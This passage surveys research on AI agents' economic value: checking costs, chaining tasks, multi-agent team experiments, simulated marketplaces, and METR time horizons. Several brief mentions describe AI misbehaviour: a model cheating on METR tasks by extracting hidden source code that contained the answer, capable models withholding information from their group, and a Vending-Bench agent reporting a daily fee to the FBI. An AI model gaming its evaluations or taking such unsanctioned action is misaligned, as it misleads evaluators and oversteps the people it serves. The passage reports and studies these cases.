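Checking also limits how much work a firm can use. Suppose the $8 pays for 15 minutes of a checker's time at $32 an hour. The checker can review 32 attempts in an eight-hour day and accepts 16 of them. If each attempt takes an agent an hour, four agents working the same eight hours keep the checker fully busy. A fifth agent or a faster model only adds to the queue. If the four agents run 24 hours a day, they produce 96 attempts, but the checker still gets through 32. The firm can hire more checkers, but it has to recruit and train them.

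### One check for several steps

Firms can reduce the time spent on checking by checking less often. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a job as a series of steps in a fixed order, with three ways of doing each step. One is for a person to do it by hand, which takes time $t^M$. Another is for a person to give it to an AI and check the result, which takes $t^A$ per attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the expected human time is $t^A/q$. This is the earlier formula for accepted work, with the run cost set to zero because the AI in the model is covered by a flat subscription.

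The third way is a chain. The AI does several neighbouring steps in a row, and a person checks only the last. For steps $\ell$ to $r$, the expected human time is

$$\frac{t^A_r}{q_\ell \, q_{\ell+1} \cdots q_r}$$

An AI might find the data, run the analysis and draft the report for a data scientist, who then checks only the report. Adding a step makes the chain more likely to fail, but the data scientist still does only one check.

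Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps. If the time units are minutes, the figures are:

| Step | By hand | One AI attempt, with its check | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% |

If each step is assigned separately, the person does steps 1 and 2 and the AI does step 3, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only about one time in four, but the work takes 15.6 minutes on average because each attempt requires only a four-minute check at the end. The AI therefore does step 2, even though a person does it better, because giving that step to the person would break the chain.

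This is why AI saves more time when the steps it can do are next to each other. In another of their examples, a job has two easy steps, which take a person 8 minutes each, and two hard ones, which take 6 minutes each. The AI succeeds at an easy step 70 percent of the time, and checking its work takes 6 minutes. A single easy step therefore takes 8.6 minutes with AI, so it is faster for a person to do it. If easy and hard steps alternate, people do the whole job in 28 minutes. If the two easy steps are next to each other, the AI can do both with one check in 12.2 minutes instead of 16, which shortens the job to 24.2 minutes.

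The best chain length grows quickly as AI becomes more reliable. For a long run of identical steps with success rate $q$, a chain of $k$ steps costs $t^A/(kq^k)$ per step, which is lowest at about $k = -1/\ln q$. The best length is therefore about three steps at 70 percent reliability, nine or ten at 90 percent, and a hundred at 99 percent. A chain of that length fails nearly two times in three, which is tolerable only if rerunning the agent costs almost nothing and checking the last step also reveals earlier mistakes. The second condition is often unrealistic, because someone who reads only the finished report may not notice that the agent used last year's data. Demirer and colleagues point out that chains can still be worthwhile if checking takes somewhat longer for each added step, as long as the extra checking costs less than doing the step separately.

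Gains from better AI also arrive unevenly. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until the quality index reaches 0.5. It then uses AI for only the easy step until the index reaches about 0.92, when it hands over both steps. Small improvements can therefore have little effect until one of them reorganises the work. The sudden displacement Restrepo describes came from the discovery of a method for a whole type of work, but in this example a small gain in reliability can have a similar effect within one firm.

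In the evidence so far, chains of AI tasks are short. Demirer and colleagues took about 18,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order, and marked those that people were already giving to Anthropic's Claude. The average run of neighbouring AI tasks was 1.45 tasks long, which is longer than under any kind of random reshuffling they tried but still close to one. After controls for the type of work, a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to go to AI if the task just before or after it did. Business processes whose order practitioners had documented used less AI when their AI-suitable steps were more scattered, but among occupations the association was too small to distinguish from zero. These are correlations, and the data on AI use come from conversations with a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about agents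 that work alone for hours.

### Hand-offs between workers

Handing work from one person to another also takes time. In the longer-run version of the model, firms can redraw jobs as well as assign steps to AI. A worker's pay depends on every skill the job needs, even while the worker is using only one of them, as when a professor wipes the board. Splitting the job avoids paying for unused skills, but one worker then has to explain to the next what has been done so far.

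Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks. If hand-offs were free, three specialists would be cheapest, at a cost of 9. With hand-offs included, three specialists cost 18.5 and one generalist costs 30. The cheapest arrangement costs 18, with one worker doing the first two tasks and another doing the third.

AI can make jobs broader or narrower. It reduces the skill a broad job requires, which makes broad jobs cheaper. It can also write the notes the next worker needs, which makes narrow jobs cheaper. The model doesn't predict which effect is larger.

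Agents could avoid much of this cost among themselves, since a copy can start with the same files and history as the agent before it. If a person does a step in the middle of the agents' work, that adds two hand-offs, one to the person and one back, which gives firms another reason to automate the step even if the person does it better.

### Weak links

Similar limits apply to whole economies. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that production needs many tasks and that more of one is a poor substitute for another. They call such tasks weak links, because the scarcest one limits total output. A number called the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one task can stand in for another, and weak links mean that it is below one. If tasks that account for a share $f$ of output become $n$ times as productive and nobody changes jobs, total output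 rises by a factor of

$$\left((1-f) + f\,n^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

When $\sigma$ is one half, this is exactly Amdahl's law. With $f = 0.9$ and $n = 1{,}000$, output rises 9.9-fold. When $\sigma$ is a quarter, it rises only 2.2-fold, and as $\sigma$ approaches one, it rises about 500-fold. Two economists who agree about what agents can do may therefore predict very different growth if they assume different values of $\sigma$. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* lists the same three determinants for research: the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

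Jones and Tonetti conclude from US data that automation helped mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of private-sector productivity growth up to 2023 would not have happened. If AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

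These dates are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they describe as "heroic" their method of measuring past automation, which was to ask ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over. About two weeks before the current version, Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted the paper as putting a detectable explosion some time after 2100. Past automation may also be a poor guide to the effects of agents. A combine harvester only harvests grain, whereas one improvement to a general model can spread to many kinds of work as soon as its owner releases it.

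*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the idea to a single worker. The quality of the product is found by multiplying the qualities of its tasks, so one badly done task lowers the quality of the whole. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker has more time for the others. Suppose an analyst divides eight hours equally among four tasks, and the quality of each equals the hours spent on it. The product scores $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 16$. If an agent does two of the tasks as well as the analyst did, the analyst can spend four hours on each of the others, and the score rises to 64. If the agent does its tasks only half as well, the score is still 16. The analyst's remaining work has become more valuable, so pay can rise even though the agent has taken over half of the tasks.

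### Where the models disagree

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual measures of AI exposure, which add up the tasks AI could do in each occupation, overstate displacement. In the chaining model, these measures can either overstate or understate it. Scattered tasks stay with people even though AI could do them, but a chain can absorb a task that looked safe because people do it better. If the analyst's two remaining tasks come at the beginning and end of the job, such as choosing the question and presenting the answer, the analyst keeps them and does them better. If they fall between the agent's tasks, the firm has a reason to give them to the agent.

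How much a bottleneck limits output also depends on whether people can move to it. Suppose 100 people work on ten equally important tasks, with ten people on each and $\sigma$ at one half. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do them in unlimited amounts. Output rises tenfold if only the original ten people work on the last task, and a hundredfold if the other 90 join them. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that everyone can move immediately, which weakens the bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti also let firms reassign workers, but once everyone has moved, output is still limited by how fast people improve. Neither assumption fits a laid-off insurance clerk who would need years of training for the remaining work.

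The models also differ on whether any weak link lasts. Restrepo expects none will, because compute can eventually do all bottleneck work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, tasks that machines still can't do well may hold back growth for decades. A firm choosing between agents and staff today has a more pressing need to know which steps still require a person and how long each step takes to check.

Weak links may slow AI's benefits but not its dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that damage to a single link can do great harm, and gives the example of someone using an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system. A firm needs every step of a job to work, but an attacker may need only one weak point. The attacker also needs to do little checking, because gaining access usually makes it obvious that the break-in worked.

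## Experiments on parallel work and response speed

Amdahl's law leaves out the overhead of coordinating agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured that overhead in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by giving the same tasks to single agents and to small teams. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design.

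### One agent or a team

The study compared five designs. A single agent works through the task alone. In an independent team, three agents work separately and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator agent divides the task among three others and checks what they send back. In a decentralized team, three agents debate for three rounds. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other. All five had the same tools and prompts, and nominally the same compute.

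| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent's score | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralized) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralized) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office tasks such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralized) | −11% (independent) |
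| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralized) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported bugs in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8 percent on Finance Agent means a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 percent.

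The agents' records help explain the two extremes. In financial analysis, one agent read the news and regulatory material, another searched company filings, and a third looked at the effects on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another and covered less material. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, placed the diorite and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, had a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and left the crafting to a third. Two of the three had nothing useful to do, and their messages used up the budget.

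Averaged over all benchmarks and designs, teams scored 0.3 percent lower than single agents. That average mostly reflects the choice of benchmarks and would be quite different without PlanCraft. Firms can learn more from the contrast between work that splits into separate searches and work in which each step depends on the one before.

### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45 percent. The figure comes from a regression on all 260 results, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

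$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the single agent's score, in standard deviations above the average. The expression reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which corresponds to a score of about 45 percent.

The statistical evidence for this is weaker than the paper suggests. The confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate includes zero. The 0.236 estimate is statistically significant only if results from the same benchmark are treated as independent, and there are only six benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues correct for this, its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105. They still call the threshold their most robust finding because the single agent's score remains a significant predictor on its own. But the coefficient for that score is positive, which means that tasks that are easy for one agent tend to be easy for teams too. It doesn't show whether adding agents helps.

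Some better evidence supports the threshold. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 cases on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, although each score rests on only 20 tasks. Three newer models tested on BrowseComp-Plus also fit the pattern. GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent alone and 48 percent in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36 to 50 percent and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34 to 48.

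Some results don't fit the threshold. On Workbench, single agents were well above it, but debating teams did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, single agents were well below it, but centralized teams did much worse. PlanCraft is both above the threshold and strictly sequential, so it can't show which of the two hurt the teams. The version published in Nature Machine Intelligence, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which seems about right.

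If the rule holds, using several agents on any given task helps less as models improve. Firms may respond by giving agents harder tasks, where a single agent again fails more than half the time.

### Errors and who catches them

In the study's most quoted figures, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. They don't measure how often teams give wrong answers. On average, independent teams failed at 63 percent of tasks, centralized teams at 54 percent and single agents at 53 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents. Error amplification on its own also did not predict scores once the regression included the other measures of coordination.

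A central check catches some mistakes. Agents sometimes lose track of a fact they established earlier, and this kind of error fell to 8.3 percent in centralized teams, from 24.1 percent in independent ones. The checker is another agent, so it uses compute but no staff time. However, centralized teams did no better than single agents on average, which suggests that the checking roughly offset the problems caused by dividing the work.

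A checker might catch more errors if it were a different model, since copies of a model share its weaknesses. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralized mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2 points higher. The weaker model lowers a mixed team's skill, so this isn't a fair test of diversity.

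Some of the loss may come from how models behave in groups. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) found that models that do well alone often do worse when they collaborate, and Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes the same problem in pairs of coding models. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, eight models had instructions to maximise their group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent. Several capable models withheld information from the others even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing corrected this, and explicit communication rules roughly doubled the results of models that had simply been bad at the task. Better training or instructions could greatly reduce these losses.

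### More agents with more compute

Holding total compute equal tests coordination, not the value of extra labour. It is like giving three analysts eight working hours to share instead of eight hours each. A firm that adds two agents to a job normally pays for their compute too, and wants to know what it gets for the extra money.

The budgets may not have been equal in practice either. Centralized teams and single agents had almost the same average score, but Kim and colleagues report 3.1 times as many successes per thousand tokens for single agents. Both can be true only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. If they did, their losses on sequential work look even worse, and extra compute may explain part of their gain on financial analysis.

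The simplest way to use more compute is to have several agents attempt the same problem separately. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 35 percent, about the single agent's score on Finance Agent, three independent attempts raise the chance of at least one correct answer to 73 percent. If the agents are copies that all fail at the same questions, the chance stays at 35 percent. Someone or something also has to recognise the correct answer, so the method works best where an automatic test can do that.

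Without such a test, the agents can vote. If three agents are each right 70 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 78 percent of the time. If each is right only 35 percent of the time and the wrong answers agree, the majority is right 28 percent of the time. So voting can help most when a single agent is already fairly good, which is roughly the reverse of the 45 percent rule.

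Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which scores kept rising with the number of agents, reaching 89 percent with five agents on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They attribute the gain to voting, which works there because the agents don't have to act on each other's mistakes. They also cite work in which debate between agents didn't reliably beat self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. If repeated answers do as well as debate, much of a team's benefit may come from the additional attempts rather than from communication between agents. The independent teams in the main study had neither a vote nor a test, so their poor results aren't evidence against repeated attempts.

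### The mythical man-month

Frederick Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software projects, argued that adding people to a late project can make it later. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for a similar effect among agents. They had groups of 1 to 32 agents build eight kinds of web application, including an online shop and a library system, and let compute grow with the group. As groups grew, total tokens kept rising, while tokens per agent fell until the group had about eight members and then rose.

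Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the efficient size because that number minimises tokens per agent, which is an odd thing to minimise. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build an application and eight agents use 20,000 each, tokens per agent fall by 80 percent but the total bill rises by 60 percent. A single agent always had the lowest total bill. A larger group could still be worth paying for if it built a better application or finished sooner, but this experiment measured neither.

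A second experiment did measure both, on five small applications. Wu and colleagues organised agents like a surgical team, an arrangement Brooks recommended, with a coordinator directing specialists. One comparison was with a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. The team completed 85.7 percent of the required functions and Claude Code 82.0 percent, using about the same number of tokens. The team took 214 seconds on average and Claude Code 160. One slow task accounts for most of that difference, and without it the averages are 152 and 143 seconds.

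The other comparison was with MetaGPT, an older system that also uses several agents in specialised roles. The surgical team completed 84 percent of the functions and MetaGPT 51 percent, but the team used four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long. When compute was about equal, the improvement in quality was small. Wu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Dat Tran and Douwe Kiela, which found that single agents beat teams at multi-step reasoning when both had the same budget of thinking tokens.

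The surgical team did not deliver the job sooner in either comparison, although speed is the benefit a buyer would most expect from parallel work. When an application takes only a few minutes to build, the coordinator's planning and merging take up a large part of that time, so parallel work can save little. The result could be different for a job that takes several weeks.

### Many jobs at once

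Agents working on separate jobs, such as the 300 customer emails, don't need to coordinate. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* studies how this kind of parallelism affects a market. In each round of its simulated job platform, AI-Work, an agent either bids for jobs or trains to improve its skills. The platform awards jobs based on price and reputation, and good work improves an agent's reputation.

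The experimenters can set how many jobs one agent may take in a round. When the limit is high, the agents with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work, since they can accept every job they are competitive for. A popular human freelancer with a full schedule has to turn clients away, which leaves work for others.

More varied work weakens the effect. The Gini coefficient ranges from 0, when everyone gets an equal share, to nearly 1, when one participant gets everything. It was 0.70 when all jobs needed the same skill and 0.24 when there were 64 skills. The agents in this test acted at random, so the concentration came from the rules of the market rather than their strategy.

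Language models then did the bidding. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, won the largest market share, 15 percent, with winning bids averaging only 55 percent of the clients' posted budgets. In a separate test, showing bidders the previous round's winning prices lowered the winning bids from 71 to 61 percent of budget. Competition between agents that can take on several jobs at once therefore passes some of the saving to buyers, at least in a market with no charge for compute.

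AI-Work has no human workers, so it can't show how many people such agents would displace. It also doesn't reward speed, because all bids in a round arrive together.

### The advantage of answering first

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which offers arrive one at a time. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented customers who want a meal or a building contractor, and businesses that compete for the order. In the larger version, an agent represents each of the 100 customers and 300 businesses.

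A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The customer's agent searches a directory and messages some restaurants. Each restaurant's agent can answer questions or send a proposal with items and prices. The customer's agent chooses when to fetch its messages and can pay for a proposal straight away or wait for others.

Customers' agents usually accepted the first proposal instead of waiting for others. They did so 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first one every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold, but it was smaller in at least one case. When GPT-4.1 chose contractors, it took the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

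The leading models' preference for whatever arrived first did not extend to the order of search results. When a search returned three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each about equally often.

### Is speed worth anything to the buyer?

In this market, it isn't. Bansal and colleagues calculate what a customer gains from an order as

$$U = V \times F - P$$

where $V$ is what the order is worth to the customer, $F$ is 1 if it includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise, and $P$ is the price. Time doesn't appear in the formula. A customer gains nothing from an early answer and may miss a cheaper or more suitable one, so taking the first offer is a flaw in the buying agent. Stopping early would make sense if reading more messages were expensive, but the formula doesn't count that cost either.

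The flaw probably leaves customers worse off. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 (set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so more of the early offers are poor.

Faster sellers have this advantage only as long as buyers' agents behave this way. The experiment had no human sellers, but a restaurant's agent that replies in two seconds would beat an owner who replies after the lunch rush, even if the owner had the better offer. Faster agents would then displace people even though no customer wanted that. A marketplace could easily remove the advantage by holding all offers for a minute and releasing them together, much as AI-Work does with bids. The customer could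 also remove it by telling the agent to wait for three offers.

Newer models may have lost the habit, but the available test can't show whether they have. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between real New York hotels in 3,600 tasks, and ran each task twice with the order of the options swapped. Five models, all small and with openly available weights, picked the hotel at the top of the list 88 to 100 percent of the time. The other 23, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, passed his test for paying attention to the options.

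However, an agent in PriceBench sees all the options at once. The leading models in Magentic Marketplace could also handle a list, but they still took the first offer that arrived. PriceBench shows how much buying habits vary between models. On the same tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at $393, and models from the same company often differed in their preferences. Testing whether one new model takes the first offer would therefore be weak evidence about the others.

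Neither simulated market can show how much human buyers would pay for faster work. AI companies evidently expect some customers to pay extra for fast mode, but their price lists don't show how many do, or whether a client who commissions a market report would pay more to have it this afternoon instead of on Friday. Researchers could test this by offering clients the same report at different combinations of price and delivery time.

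Ordinary purchases of agents' work won't show how much buyers value speed, because a buyer who chooses an agent over a person usually saves money as well as time, and may care only about the money.

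## Experiments on long running, memory and tool access

Agents don't tire, but a longer job gives them more chances to make a mistake, and an early mistake can spoil the work that follows. An agent that checks 900 separate expense claims can start each one with an empty context window, so it treats the last claim the same way as the first. But an agent that spends a week rebuilding one database has to build on its earlier work, including any mistakes.

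### What tiredness costs people

The classic experiment on monitoring grew out of wartime concern that radar operators were missing submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half-hour. People who alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests did not get worse.

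Compliance with routine care rules also falls during a shift. In *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015) used electronic records of hand-washing in 35 hospitals and found that compliance fell by 8.7 percentage points over a typical 12-hour shift.

The evidence on repeated decisions is weaker. *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) found that Israeli parole boards granted about 65 percent of requests at the start of a session, almost none at the end, and about 65 percent again after a food break. Critics replied that prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to come last in a session. A study of large-scale healthcare data found no evidence of decision fatigue (Andersson and colleagues, 2025, *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*).

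So tiredness lowers accuracy in dull work by perhaps ten points, and employers can avoid most of that loss by paying for rest. Staffing a post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time people, or 8.4 if they rest for half of their working time. For this kind of work, an agent's tirelessness mainly saves the wages of the relief staff.

### METR's time horizon

For long jobs, the usual measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays experienced professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and a program scores the results. METR then fits a curve for each agent:

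$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $P$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve falls. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is $h$, the length at which it succeeds half the time.

The name "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed, so a two-hour horizon might mean 20 minutes of running. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could split them up. The horizon is therefore very relevant to the database example but has little to do with the expense claims.

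AI time horizons, the length of tasks AI can complete measured by how long they take people, have grown very quickly. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) reported a doubling time of 207 days. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months.

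The trend is better established than any single horizon. Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Few people will spend several days on a test, so METR often has to estimate how long the longest tasks take. METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its previous suite, and most of the times in the new one are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and every variation changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

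Human completion time is also an uneven measure of how hard a task is for AI. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Cheating can also affect the measurements. METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted runs in which the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

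### The constant failure rate

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its chance of getting through a task of length $t$ is then

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

and $h$ is a half-life, as for a radioactive atom. A task twice as long amounts to two tasks in a row, and the agent has to survive both:

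$$P(2t) = 2^{-2t/h} = P(t)^2$$

If the agent succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, it succeeds on 64 percent of two-hour tasks and 41 percent of four-hour tasks. By the same formula, the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon.

High reliability is much further off. An agent with a 40-hour half-life would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of up to 13 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. As with chains of tasks, small gains in reliability let an agent complete much longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that does so 99.9 percent of the time has an even chance of completing 693.

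The data depart from Ord's model in a consistent direction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, while Ord's model predicts about three times. Success falls sooner than predicted on short tasks and then more slowly on long ones. Fergus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports the same shape for both AI models and people. The table applies each result to a person or AI model that succeeds at 80 percent of tasks of a certain length.

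| Basis | Success on tasks twice as long |
|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 64% |
| METR's curves, 80% horizon four to six times shorter | 67–70% |
| Hamilton's fit for leading models | 66–71% |
| Hamilton's fit for people | 75% |

By this measure, longer tasks reduce people's performance less than agents', even though people tire. A likely reason is that people notice and fix more of their own mistakes. The people who attempt long tasks may also be better at them or more willing to persist.

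In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that an agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. The curves can't establish that either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. If half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of thirty minutes, the agent succeeds at 59 percent of one-hour tasks. A constant failure rate across all tasks would imply 59 percent squared, or 35 percent, for two-hour tasks. The true figure is 47 percent, because nearly all the successes at that length are on easy tasks. The pooled failure rate therefore appears to fall even though the rate for each task is constant. GPT-5's results show such a mixture. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

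Zhao avoids the problem by using repeated runs. If each task has its own constant failure rate, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same rate. The horizon for four successes in a row should then be four times shorter than for one success. Another analysis that Zhao cites found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. This suggests the failure rate rises as tasks get longer, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

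In METR's older data, Zhao's own estimates point the same way for all five leading models. The newer data are less clear, since the result disappears for all ten leading models when he uses only tasks with measured human times. None of his main estimates shows a falling rate. He can't tell whether errors build up during a task or long tasks are harder for agents in ways that human time doesn't capture. Settling that would require giving agents the same task at different lengths.

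### Longer and longer runs

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that is equally easy at every step. The model receives a list of words with a number for each. At every turn it gets some of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Models that did the first step perfectly still became less accurate as the run went on.

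Errors in the model's own record of earlier answers caused part of the decline. When the experimenters edited that record to contain more wrong answers, the model made more mistakes afterwards, and larger models did no better. Models trained to reason before answering didn't show this effect, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000 steps in one go. In the models that did show it, the decline resembled fatigue, but a firm can reverse it in a moment, without paying wages, by clearing the record.

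*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a more realistic test, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, orders stock by email and sets prices. A run could last for months of simulated time and use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 at the end of five runs, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. The one person who tried the task ended with $844.

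Agents assumed that orders had arrived when they hadn't, sent the machine's restocker to collect the missing goods, and never recovered. In one run, the agent decided to close the business, found that the daily fee continued, and reported it to the FBI as a crime. Agents rarely failed because they couldn't keep running or ran out of context, and the failures did not cluster around the point at which the context window filled up. Newer models did much better on a harder version of the test that lasts a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro averaged $5,478 in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,018 three months later.

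In Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), early users wrote that the model stayed coherent over billions of tokens in one thread. They had no comparison run, but their report fits the trend. If long runs fail mainly because mistakes go uncorrected, better models should gain more from tirelessness, and that gain would be partly due to skill.

Time horizons are still much shorter on real work than on METR's tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons estimated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives those internal horizons as about 16 and 9 minutes. Part of the gap may come from Naam's conversion of scores on another index into METR horizons, and employees probably hand over some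 tasks that nobody could do as described. Still, METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. Agents can work for hours on more open-ended tasks without producing anything the buyer wants. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that, in its update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

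### What an agent can recall

An agent's knowledge sits in three places, and each loses information differently. The model's weights hold what it learned in training, the context window holds information about the current job, and external files or databases hold everything else.

Language models don't reliably recall facts from their weights. On *SimpleQA*, OpenAI's 2024 set of short factual questions with one right answer each, GPT-4o answered 38 percent correctly without looking anything up. Recall can also depend on which way a question is asked. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33 percent of the time.

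The context window is more dependable, though accuracy drops as it fills. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions that came with twenty documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model was right 76 percent of the time when that document came first and 54 percent when it came tenth, slightly below the 56 percent it scored with no documents.

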